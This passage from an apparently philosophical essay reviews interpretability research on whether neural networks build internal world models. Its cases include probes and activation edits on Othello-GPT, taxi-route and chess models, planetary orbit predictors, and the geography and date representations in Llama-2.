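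### Editing the board

To apply the use test, Li and colleagues introduced errors into the internal board. They took the network's activations after a partial game and adjusted them until the nonlinear probe's output showed a different state for one chosen square. Then they let the network finish its calculation and recorded which moves it predicted.

Suppose a game opens at C5, and a researcher edits the network's representation of D5 from black back to white. If the network relies on that representation, its predictions should fit the altered board. It should no longer predict C6 for White, because the disc on D5 that C6 would have trapped is now white. It should still predict C4 and E6, and should now also predict B5, D3 and F5. No legal game reaches this altered board, since Black's first move always turns a disc.

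The score for each case is the number of illegal moves among the model's top predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them, judged on the edited board. The edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12 over 1,000 positions that can occur in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach. The second result is more striking because the network cannot have memorized how games continue from a position that never occurs. But it could still be relying on familiar parts of the position, since whether a move is legal depends on single lines of at most eight squares, and each line may be common even if the whole board is impossible.

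Nanda and colleagues obtained the same effect more simply, by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations at every layer. This reduced average errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also found a linear encoding of which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it, as if a flip had not happened, reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained networks of different sizes and found that their predictions did not always rely on the board a probe could read from them. The smallest network, with one layer, chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it. But editing this internal board did not change the network's predictions in the expected way. In the eight-layer network, edits to the middle layers changed predictions as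 expected, but edits to the last two had no effect, even though the probe was close to its highest accuracy there.

The evidence from naturally occurring errors is also mixed. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the whole board was correct and the earliest layer at which the predicted moves were correct. From about move 30, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. Probes also recovered the board less accurately towards the end of the game. In those positions, an error in the board often can't determine the moves, presumably because simpler cues are enough when few squares remain empty. Yet edits still worked after move 30, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

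Othello-GPT therefore passes the use test for most of the game. The result is unusually precise because the predictions shift to the moves that the altered board allows. This shows that the network relies on a state that corresponds to the board, but a state that only summarised the move list in the right way would also pass.

### How the network works out the board

The network seems to use many separate local rules instead of the one rule that people who know Othello apply everywhere, that trapped discs change colour. An analysis that researchers posted on an online forum in 2024 called this a "bag of heuristics". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from that analysis. One neuron, a single unit of the network, implements the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and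 D4 should shift towards "theirs". This is correct if the discs on B4 and C4 were trapped between A4 and D4, but wrong if the move to A4 was legal because of a different line and those discs kept their colour. The network then needs other rules to correct the mistake, and separate rules for other parts of the board.

Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a sequence of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. In one of the later layers, these trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). The researchers then switched off the neurons associated with one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions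 where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern did. The effect is specific to the pattern, but the probability usually did not fall this far, which suggests that other mechanisms also support the move. Singh and colleagues also cite Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership forward from move to move and do not follow rules of this kind.

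The editing experiments show that, for most of the game, a state corresponding to the board comes between the moves and the network's predictions. Heuristics can produce such a state just as a general procedure can, so the network's use of them does not show, as some people think, that it has no world model. That conclusion would follow if the heuristics led directly from moves to predictions. Human vision relies on shortcuts too, and Burge does not count that against it. The heuristics do weaken the claim that the network has learned the rule of Othello in a general form. They also suggest that it would make mistakes in unusual positions that a person who knew the rule would avoid.

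### Moves determine the board

All of this is consistent with a deflationary description. If m₁ … mₜ are the moves so far, the rules of Othello give exactly one board,

Bₜ = F(m₁ … mₜ)

A sequence of Othello moves allows only one possible board. Even when passes are unrecorded, the rules settle whose turn it is, because a player passes only when there is no legal move. Othello-GPT therefore computes a function of its input, as a calculator does. Burge explains vision in terms of accuracy and error because vision has to overcome underdetermination, which is absent in Othello. The dissociation test can also reveal little here, since a state that tracks F will match the board in every legal game.

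The best reply is that the moves determine the board only when the rules are given, and nobody gave the network the rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, made this uncertainty part of the task. They trained networks on mixtures of games that use the same board and the same names for moves but follow different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The same opening can then be legal in two games and lead to two different boards. The best possible prediction for the next move x after moves s is

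P(x | s) = P(g₁ | s)·L₁(x)/n₁ + P(g₂ | s)·L₂(x)/n₂

where P(g₁ | s) is the probability that the first game is being played, L₁(x) is 1 if x is legal in that game and 0 if not, and n₁ is the number of legal moves there. The other terms do the same for the second game.

The networks came close to this ideal, all scoring above 0.98 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the best possible prediction. Chawla and colleagues also found a component in the middle layers that carries information about which game is in progress. Altering this component changed which rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening, while a comparable control change did not.

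So a network of this kind can handle input that fits more than one board. The resemblance to perception is still limited, because the network only has to distinguish between two functions of the moves, while a retinal image could have indefinitely many causes. The original Othello-GPT was trained on one game, so its input did not have this ambiguity. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) extends this kind of study to poker, which is a more natural case because the betting does not reveal for certain which cards an opponent holds.

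Another reply is that representation does not require underdetermination. A blindfold chess player hears only the moves, which completely determine the position, yet few would doubt that the player represents it. This is a good reason not to rule out representation just because the network's internal state is a function of its input. However, the blindfold player learned what a position is by looking at boards, and Othello-GPT was trained only on moves. The lack of underdetermination therefore removes Burge's main reason for crediting the network with representation, but it does not show that the network has none.

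A dissociation test may still be able to show whether the internal state represents the board or merely summarises which moves can legally follow. Late in a game, every row, column and diagonal through a given square may be full. No later move can then flip the disc on that square or use it to trap another. Its colour is still a fact about the board but no longer affects the rest of the record. A researcher could check whether probes recover the colours of such discs as well as those of comparable discs that still matter. Nanda and colleagues observed that accuracy fell near the end of games, which might mean that the network keeps only what it needs for prediction. They point out that the network might also be worse at long games.

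### Games without a physical board

Beckmann and Queloz explain the Othello result with a story about a listener that follows a game only by hearing it and calls out legal moves. The players find a grid of two kinds of seeds beside the listener that shows the exact state of their game, so the natural conclusion is that it has been tracking their board. In the story, there is a board for the seeds to match. But Li and colleagues generated their 20 million games with a program that produced lists of moves, without anyone placing discs on a board. If the network's states are about a board, it is not obvious which one.

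One candidate for what the network represents is the memory of the program that produced the games. To choose only legal moves, the program had to store the position in some form, and the stored position helped cause each token that followed. It was a physical state beyond the text, so it suits theories of representation that require a causal connection. But it is a strange thing for the network to represent, and it no longer exists when a researcher types in a new list of moves.

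The championship games are a better source of real positions because people played them. But the network trained on those games made illegal moves far more often than the one trained on synthetic games, and probes recovered its board less accurately. The evidence is therefore weaker for the games in which it would be easier to identify what the network represents. This may be because there were far fewer championship games, but it means that the main results do not come from games between people.

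A more convincing answer is that the network represents positions in the abstract. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes this approach, treating the target as a process that updates board configurations, together with a condition on which moves are legal. On this view, the network can represent a position without any discs existing, just as a person can analyse a position no one has played. An experiment by Chawla and colleagues supports the idea that what the network learns is not tied to particular tokens. They trained a network on ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with the names of the squares scrambled. The directions that encode the board in the two games looked unrelated at first, but after a rotation their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for a random baseline.

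If the network's states represent abstract positions, theories that identify what a state represents by its distal cause no longer apply, because abstract positions do not cause anything. Defenders of the textual reading can also easily define nearly the same structure in terms of text, by grouping together all the move lists that allow the same continuations. The Othello findings are therefore good evidence that a network can represent something not stated in its input, but much weaker evidence that it can represent a particular thing outside the text, such as a city.

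### Whether a player-relative encoding is objective

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes the mine-and-theirs encoding as "egocentric". That might seem to count against its representing an objective world, because Burge requires perception to separate features of the environment from their effects on the perceiver. The code for an untouched disc switches between "mine" and "theirs" with every move.

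Much of this worry comes from the names. The network is not one of the players, and it predicts moves for both. The encoding tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, which is a fact about the game that changes every turn. Similarly, when a person turns around, a cup that was on their left is now on their right, and seeing it there is not a mistake. The network hasn't lost the fixed colours either, because a nonlinear probe can recover them. The records never mention colour, so the network could represent "black" only as "belonging to whoever moved first".

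The demands of prediction do seem to have shaped the encoding. Othello's rules are the same for both players, so if every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other side, the same moves would be legal. A network that only has to predict legal moves therefore needs to distinguish the mover's discs from the opponent's, but does not need to represent which are black and which are white. In Burge's terms, the encoding looks more like getting something done than getting something right, though it could be both useful and accurate.

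Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. The first linear probes failed because researchers assumed that the network would represent pieces as black or white, the obvious categories for anyone looking at the board. When a probe fails to find a property in a language model, the model may still encode the same facts in different terms.

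## Whether models treat the same situation alike when it is reached by different routes

The Othello openings C4 E3 F6 E6 F5 and C4 E3 F5 E6 F6 reach the same position, although Black plays F5 and F6 in opposite orders. Both start from the tournament set-up, with White on D4 and E5 and Black on D5 and E4. In both, Black's C4 turns the disc on D4, White's E3 turns the one on E4, and each of the next three moves turns the disc on E5. Black ends up with C4, D4, D5, E5, F5 and F6, White has E3, E4 and E6, and it is White's turn.

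*Learning to Play* (2026) uses the usual term, transposition, for an identical position reached through a different move history. A model that tracks the board should continue both games the same way, while a model that relies on the latest moves might not. Transpositions therefore allow a clean version of the invariance test, which rests on Dretske's and Schulte's idea that many inputs can produce the same internal state.

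Othello also provides cases for the discrimination test. If Black opens at C4, White's legal replies are C3, C5 and E3. If Black opens at D3, the board is different but the legal replies are the same. If White then plays C3, Black can play C2 after the C4 opening, because this traps the disc on C3 between C2 and C4, but not after the D3 opening. A model could therefore predict every legal reply to both openings without telling the two boards apart.

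### Comparing continuations

Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They studied deterministic finite automata, which are systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. All histories that lead to the same state allow the same continuations. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if the automaton has no redundant states, then for any two states some continuation is allowed from one but not the other. For the openings C4 and D3, "C3 C2" is such a continuation.

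Checking only the next move can miss these differences. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect 4 in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, because only a small share of the possible states have a full column.

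The two measures therefore look at longer continuations. A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 0.01. For two histories s₁ and s₂, let T be the shortest continuations that are legal after s₁ but not after s₂, and let M be the shortest continuations that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Then

precision = share of M that is legal after s₁ but not after s₂

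recall = share of T that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂

To measure distinction, the researchers chose pairs of histories that lead to different states and calculated both scores. To measure compression, they chose pairs that lead to the same state. T is then empty, so M should be empty too, and a pair scores 1 if M is empty and 0 otherwise. They sampled 30 continuations from the model after s₁ and checked whether it also accepted them after s₂. Compression is a strict measure, because a pair failed if the model gave even one token a probability below the threshold.

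### Taxi routes and Othello games

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. They wrote each taxi ride as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained models to predict the next direction. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes varied to imitate traffic, and some from random walks. Nearly all the models' top-ranked turns were legal, and linear probes recovered the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. When the model trained on shortest routes connected new pairs of places, 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible.

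The researchers also tested the two copies of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on random games.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with variations | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
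| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games nearly passes both tests. The tests examine only the network's behaviour, without probes, and the result agrees with the earlier evidence that the network relies on an internal board.

The championship copy scores badly, but the score may partly penalise good prediction. In games between people, the order of the moves can show which openings a player prefers, so a good predictor might continue two transposed games differently. It would also give little probability to legal moves that experts avoid, which lowers recall. Neither effect explains the copy's failures when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The share of games that it completed legally fell from 100 per cent to about 70 per cent with 1 per cent of moves replaced, and to 5 per cent or less with 10 per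 cent replaced. The copy trained on random games stayed at 96 per cent or above.

Detours had a similar effect on the taxi models. In the harsher version of this test, the researchers replaced a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, while keeping the destination reachable. When they replaced 10 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99 per cent to 6 per cent. For the model trained on random walks, 93 per cent of routes were still valid when they replaced half the turns, and 51 per cent when they replaced three-quarters.

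Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by this better model's routes, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the map of the city. However, the model's compression score was perfect for the next turn alone and fell to 0.50 only for longer continuations. The score does not show what goes wrong further along the route.

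They also tried the measures on ordinary language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. Llama-2-70B, which is text-only, solved 77 per cent of fully specified puzzles but had a compression score of 0.08. GPT-4 solved all of them and scored 0.21. These models judged each continuation by reasoning in words, and a pair failed if even one of its five judgements was inconsistent. Occasional slips in reasoning would therefore also lower the scores.

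### A correct map behind incorrect routes

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the taxi model trained on random walks and reached a very different conclusion. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The encoded position also passes the use test. When they edited it to place the taxi at a different intersection one move from its destination, the model chose the correct turn from the new intersection in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when they used the encodings of random intersections.

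Beckmann and colleagues then looked at 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair ending at the same intersection. The activations at the end of both routes indicated the correct intersection in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression measure. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the activations still indicated the right intersection for both routes 99.8 per cent of the time. The model represented the two routes as leading to the same place, and its errors occurred later, on the way to a distant destination.

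The mistakes arise from how the model stores the map. It encodes more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its activations. When a ride has lasted a long time and the destination is still far away, the signal for the correct intersection weakens, and the signal for another can exceed it and lead to an illegal turn. Such states made up 0.1 per cent of all states in ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent in a harder test, where 57 per cent of the illegal turns happened in them. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout, compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691, so the weakened signal explains some of the failures but perhaps not all.

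By the same standard of 90 per cent accuracy, researchers could identify only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections in the two models trained on shortest routes. These models seem to lack a consistent state for most places. In both Othello and Manhattan, training on random sequences produced the more consistent model, probably because random sequences reach each state by many more routes.

Longer training also helps. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one and obtained a compression score of 0.65. Adding a second objective, predicting the model's own next internal state, raised the score to 0.71. The evidence is mixed on training models to predict several tokens ahead. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*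 (2026) reports that it improves compression on the taxi data, but Teoh and colleagues found no gain.

### Learning new tasks from a few examples

A model might track the state when predicting moves but not use it for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by fine-tuning, or training an already trained model further on a new task. They reasoned that if the model organizes what it knows around the state, the state should guide how it generalizes from a few examples.

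For Othello, they assigned 0 or 1 at random to each board and fine-tuned a model on 100 move sequences labelled with the numbers of their boards. They recorded the model's predictions for other sequences and repeated the procedure with 100 sets of labels. Writing f(x) for the fine-tuned model's prediction after moves x, and φ(x) for the board those moves produce, the two measures are

respecting state = P( f(x) = f(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

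distinguishing state = 1 − P( f(x) = f(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. All the test sequences came from rearranging the moves of the same ten-move openings, so that a model could not score well just by noticing which squares the players had used.

The main result is for a transformer, the type of network used in Othello-GPT and most language models. After it was trained on Othello games, its first choice of move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, but after fine-tuning it scored only 0.703 for respecting state and 0.624 for distinguishing it. The same kind of network with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843 after the same fine-tuning. Learning to predict moves did not make the network treat transposed openings more alike, and it made the network worse at separating different boards. The results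 for other kinds of network were more mixed. In a simple recurrent network, earlier training raised the score for respecting state from 0.228 to 0.632 but lowered the score for distinguishing it from 0.990 to 0.797.

Predicting random labels is an unusual task, though. A network's activations carry information about the order of the moves as well as the board, and a network fine-tuned on 100 examples can learn to use either. The low scores show that the network did not rely mainly on the board when it learned the new task, but it may still represent the board.

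In the same study, Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to say whether black or white had more discs, which depends on who owns every disc on the board. The transformer already trained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the one without that training. It had evidently learned something about ownership from predicting moves, and could use it for a question that never came up in the move lists.

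### Grouping boards by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggested that the networks sort boards by which moves are legal next. Such a network would treat the positions after C4 and D3 as the same. To test this, they split the score for distinguishing states by whether the two different boards had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.625 when the legal moves differed and 0.458 when they were the same. All five kinds of network scored lower when the legal moves were the same. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to write out the board, the boards it got wrong often still had exactly the right legal moves.

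The gap is real, but a network that sorted boards only by their legal moves would have scored 0 on the second kind of pair. Boards with the same legal moves probably also resemble each other in other ways, which would make them harder for any learner to separate. Cao and colleagues provide some evidence that Othello-GPT represents details that a list of legal moves does not contain. Their linear probes could distinguish three kinds of illegal move: those onto an occupied square, those that trap nothing, and those that would have been legal for the other player.

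The taxi model shows that a network can group states by their legal moves and still tell them apart. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups, each with its own set of legal turns. For 91 per cent of intersections, the encoding was more similar to the average of its own group than to that of any other. The researchers could also identify nearly every intersection from the activations. In a smaller model that they followed through training, legal turns could be read from the encodings before intersections within a group could be reliably told apart. The grouping also limits the damage when the model mistakes one intersection for another in the same group, since a turn that is legal at one is usually legal at the other.

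### Boards that a model writes out

Two chess games with the same pieces on the same squares are not always in the same situation. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that they can differ in castling rights, en passant captures and the history of repeated positions, all of which can affect the rest of the game. A model may therefore be correct to continue two such games differently.

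Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 games, cut off at various lengths between 5 and 50 moves, and asked it to write out the board. They then sampled sequences of m legal moves from the model's board and calculated p_m, the share that were also legal from the true board. Counting wrong squares instead would be misleading, because a board that is missing only a king has just one wrong square but makes no sense as a position.

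With m = 4, the average score fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to about 0.015 for the longest. If each move had the same chance p of being legal on the true board, p₄ would equal p⁴, so p would be about 0.88 for the shortest games and 0.35 for the longest. Random boards scored about 0.0008 even after five moves. GPT-4o's own next move was almost always legal.

GPT-4o can therefore play legally from positions that it cannot write out correctly. It might represent the board only roughly, but well enough to find one legal move, or it might represent the board more accurately than it can write it out. Harang and colleagues accept that writing out the wrong board does not prove that the model has failed to track the game. GPT-4o also accepts images, so it is not a text-only model.

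Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for failures more aggressively. They trained 24 networks on chess games and had a program play against them. The program always chose the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely. One network, trained to predict the next token in ten million random games, made an illegal move in 97.2 per cent of these attacks, compared with 17.2 per cent when its opponent played the moves to which the network gave the highest probability. All 24 networks made at least one illegal move.

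Balogh and Jelasity also found that in most of the networks, the board recovered by a probe had no causal effect on the predicted moves. This conflicts with the editing experiments on Othello-GPT. However, they read the board from the last layer, and edits to the last layers had no effect in Othello networks either, so the result might be different for an earlier layer.

### Orbits without Newton's law

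Vafa and colleagues' 2025 study also included a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. It learned from ten million solar systems, and its predictions of where the planets would go next reached an R² above 0.9999. In Newton's mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The force between a planet and its sun follows from that state:

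F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1 per cent of the forces along the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not mention distance at all. A simple predictor that received the true state led to Newton's formula every time.

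Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the coordinates were tokenized. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so the model had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe on its token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86.

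In a simpler version of the task, Liu and colleagues gave transformers the coordinates as plain numbers. A transformer given only the two latest positions encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999. One given 100 positions encoded the force with an R² of about 0.9, but it encoded the dimensions of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998 and predicted the orbit more accurately.

The second transformer had learned something closer to Kepler's description of orbits than to Newton's. In these simulations every sun pulls with the same strength, so an ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the rest of the orbit, just as position and velocity do. A model can therefore represent the orbit while encoding force poorly, just as the Othello model could represent the board without a linear encoding of black and white. Liu and colleagues still prefer the Newtonian version because they expect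 it to work in situations unlike the training data. Their evidence comes from probes, so it is not known whether their models would learn the law of gravitation from a few examples.

### What a failure shows

A low score on these tests can mean that the model has no state for the situation, that its state is too coarse, or that it did not use its state for the new task. Each explanation fits some of the models. The taxi models trained on shortest routes appear to have no stable state for most intersections. Coarse states explain some of the errors in Othello, where networks are worse at telling apart boards that have the same legal moves.

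The best example of a network not using a state it represents comes from comparing two studies by Vafa and colleagues. In the 2024 study, an Othello network trained on random games treated transposed openings alike in 98 per cent of pairs when predicting moves. In the 2025 study, a similar network scored only about 0.70 for respecting state when learning arbitrary labels. The networks were not identical, but the difference in task more likely explains the gap. Predicting legal moves requires the board, whereas a network can fit 100 arbitrary labels using any features of its activations that happen to correlate with them.

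A model's failure to treat the same situation alike is therefore weak evidence on its own. Consistent internal states can produce inconsistent behaviour, so researchers also need to look at the activations, as Beckmann and colleagues did. Relying on activations alone can also mislead them. Vafa and colleagues' probes recovered the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases from models trained on shortest routes, even though these models did badly on the tests of compression, distinction and detours.

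Human size constancy weakens in unusual conditions, so people in the street look tiny from the top of a tall building. Similarly, the taxi model's errors are concentrated in states that were rare in its training data.

The errors are different, however. When size constancy is incomplete, perceived size is pulled towards the image, which is the proximal input. When the taxi model loses track of its location, it tends to confuse intersections that offer the same turns more than intersections that are close together on the map. Its errors are pulled towards whatever matters for predicting the next token. This is to be expected if the network learned the map only because it helped with prediction, and the map is still a map of Manhattan. The pattern suggests where to look for mistakes in a language model's knowledge of real places, since two cities that people write about in similar ways may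 be easier to confuse than two cities that are close together.

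## Places, dates and stars decoded from language models

The taxi models learned a single city from routes written for the experiment. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether ordinary text teaches a model where real places are. They examined existing models trained to predict general text: Llama-2, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six Pythia models.

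### Coordinates and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists. Three contain places, with 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The other three contain 37,539 historical figures; 31,321 songs, films and books; and 28,389 newspaper headlines. For the world list, they kept only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, because a model's training text may contain almost nothing about more obscure places.

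They probed the activations at the last token of each name. Let A be a table with one row of activations per name, and let Y hold the true coordinates or dates. Their probe uses ridge regression, which chooses the weights

Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes memorising harder, and λ sets the balance between the two. The table gives R² on held-out names at a layer 60 per cent of the way through each model.

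| Model | World | US | New York | Year of death | Songs, films, books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

Larger models score higher on every list. Scores also rise through the first half of a model's layers and then level off. Nonlinear probes never improved R² by more than about 0.02, unlike in Othello, where researchers needed them to decode black and white discs. The New York list has the lowest scores, probably because few people write about most of the city's schools and bus depots.

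The scores for the world list need some discounting, partly because static word vectors also yield a rough map. Another reason is that about a quarter of the list's names included a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The model has already processed "Iowa" by the last token, so the input itself supplies much of the location. Song names also include the artist, which narrows down the date.

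Asking Llama-2-70B for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name, or hinting that the place was in New York, barely changed the score. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered it somewhat less. The model therefore seems to retrieve a place's location when it processes the name, whether or not the prompt mentions location.

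### How much geography the probe supplies

A probe could score highly even if the model encoded no coordinates. Suppose the model's activations contained a separate marker for each country but no information about where the countries are. The probe could give the marker for Mozambique a weight equal to Mozambique's latitude, do the same for every other country, and so place each city near the middle of its country. The geography would have come from the coordinates the researchers used to fit the probe.

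Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes without any places from one country and then applied them to that country. For each place, they measured the proximity error, the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out the country raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. For places in New York, leaving out a borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not much better than guessing. Leaving out a century raised the error for the dates of historical figures much less, from 0.115 to 0.119.

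Markers for individual countries cannot explain these results, because the probe could not learn a weight for the missing country's marker. But the probe tended to put the missing country on the correct side of the map and in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that markers for larger regions would produce that pattern. Word associations would also produce it. The test therefore shows that the model's activations relate countries to their neighbours, but not that they contain a map with coordinates.

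A more flexible probe gives a better idea of what the activations contain. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) searched for any functions of location that could be read linearly from Llama-2-7B, rather than choosing latitude and longitude in advance. After Modell rotated 32 of these functions to make them easier to interpret, many singled out individual American states. The corresponding functions for release dates separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Some of the functions were easier to read from the activations than the coordinates themselves.

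The map may still come from the model rather than the probe, because the model may encode position at several scales at once. Someone who knows that a town is in Utah, for example, knows something about where it is. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that a model locates each place by combining reference points at several levels of detail.

*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a few pairs of texts instead of fitting a probe to thousands of labelled examples. Each pair comes from opposite ends of a scale, such as an early and a late speech. The researchers took the vectors that commercial models output for whole texts, added up the differences within the pairs to get a direction, and ranked other texts by how closely their vectors pointed that way. This recovered a meaningful order in time and space. However,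 a president's speech from 1991 contains many clues to its date, so the result is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than a date recovered from a person's name.

### Editing dates and locations

Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose activation tracked location or date. One neuron in Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they gave the model a prompt of the form "was written in 19" and held this neuron at different values, the most probable next digit changed. They also set individual neurons to zero and selected the ten passages for each neuron in which the model's predictions worsened most. For one neuron, these included a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in "Europe". The loss on "Europe" rose by 1.97, so its probability fell to about a seventh of its former value. Because the passages were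 selected for the largest effects, they show that a neuron can influence predictions but don't measure how much it usually matters.

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) edited dates more systematically. They asked Llama-2-13B for birth years and fitted a probe to its answers, including any mistakes, rather than to the correct years. Seven directions in the activations were enough to predict these answers with an R² of 0.91. The model correctly gave 1902 as the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper. As the researchers pushed the activations further along one of the seven directions, the answer moved through 1929, 1957 and 1968 to 2012, and pushing the other way took it back to 1880. Along some of the other directions the answer changed less smoothly, and in one case it went to 1619 before returning to the nineteenth century.

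Modell ran a similar experiment on 1,400 songs, films and books, adding a vector for a target year to the activations at the last token of the title. This made the model more likely to name a year within two years of the target. The intervention worked best around layers 8 and 14 of 32 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards, perhaps because the model has already passed the date to later tokens by then.

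These experiments provide good evidence that Llama-2 uses the encoded date when it states the date, but they do not show that it uses the date for anything else. If the model encodes when Popper was born, editing that date should also change its answer about whether Popper was older than Wittgenstein. The experiments did not include such questions, so the edited state could be little more than a preparation for saying a particular number.

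In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this by editing a city's coordinates and checking which country the model named. They used GPT-Neo, a text-only model with 1.3 billion parameters, and a probe for latitude and longitude. They changed the city's activations in the twelfth layer in 80 small steps. Each step moved the probe's prediction closer to the city's true location in one version and farther from it in the other. The model then had to complete a sentence saying that the city "is located in the country of".

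Moving the activations towards the correct coordinates raised the share of correct countries by only 0.0018, while moving them away reduced it to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first edit helped so little because GPT-Neo was already doing about as well as it could.

That is plausible, but the drop might instead have occurred because the edit damaged the model's processing in general. Pushing activations away from the right location has no natural end, unlike pushing them towards it, where the probe's error cannot fall below zero. After 80 steps, the activations could be unlike any that the later layers normally receive. In a related test, random changes to the activations had no effect on a classifier that named the country, which counts against the idea that any disturbance would cause the drop. But random changes in many directions may largely cancel out, whereas the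 experiment pushed steadily in a few.

A targeted edit avoids this ambiguity. When Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo's activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as expected if the model's internal state carries location. However, the change was too small to alter the predicted country, and the scores came from a classifier the researchers had trained on GPT-Neo's last layer, not from the model's own next-word predictions. The evidence from the use test is therefore stronger for dates than for places, and even a complete success would not show whether the state is about the city or about how people write about it.

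### Relations between places and unseen districts

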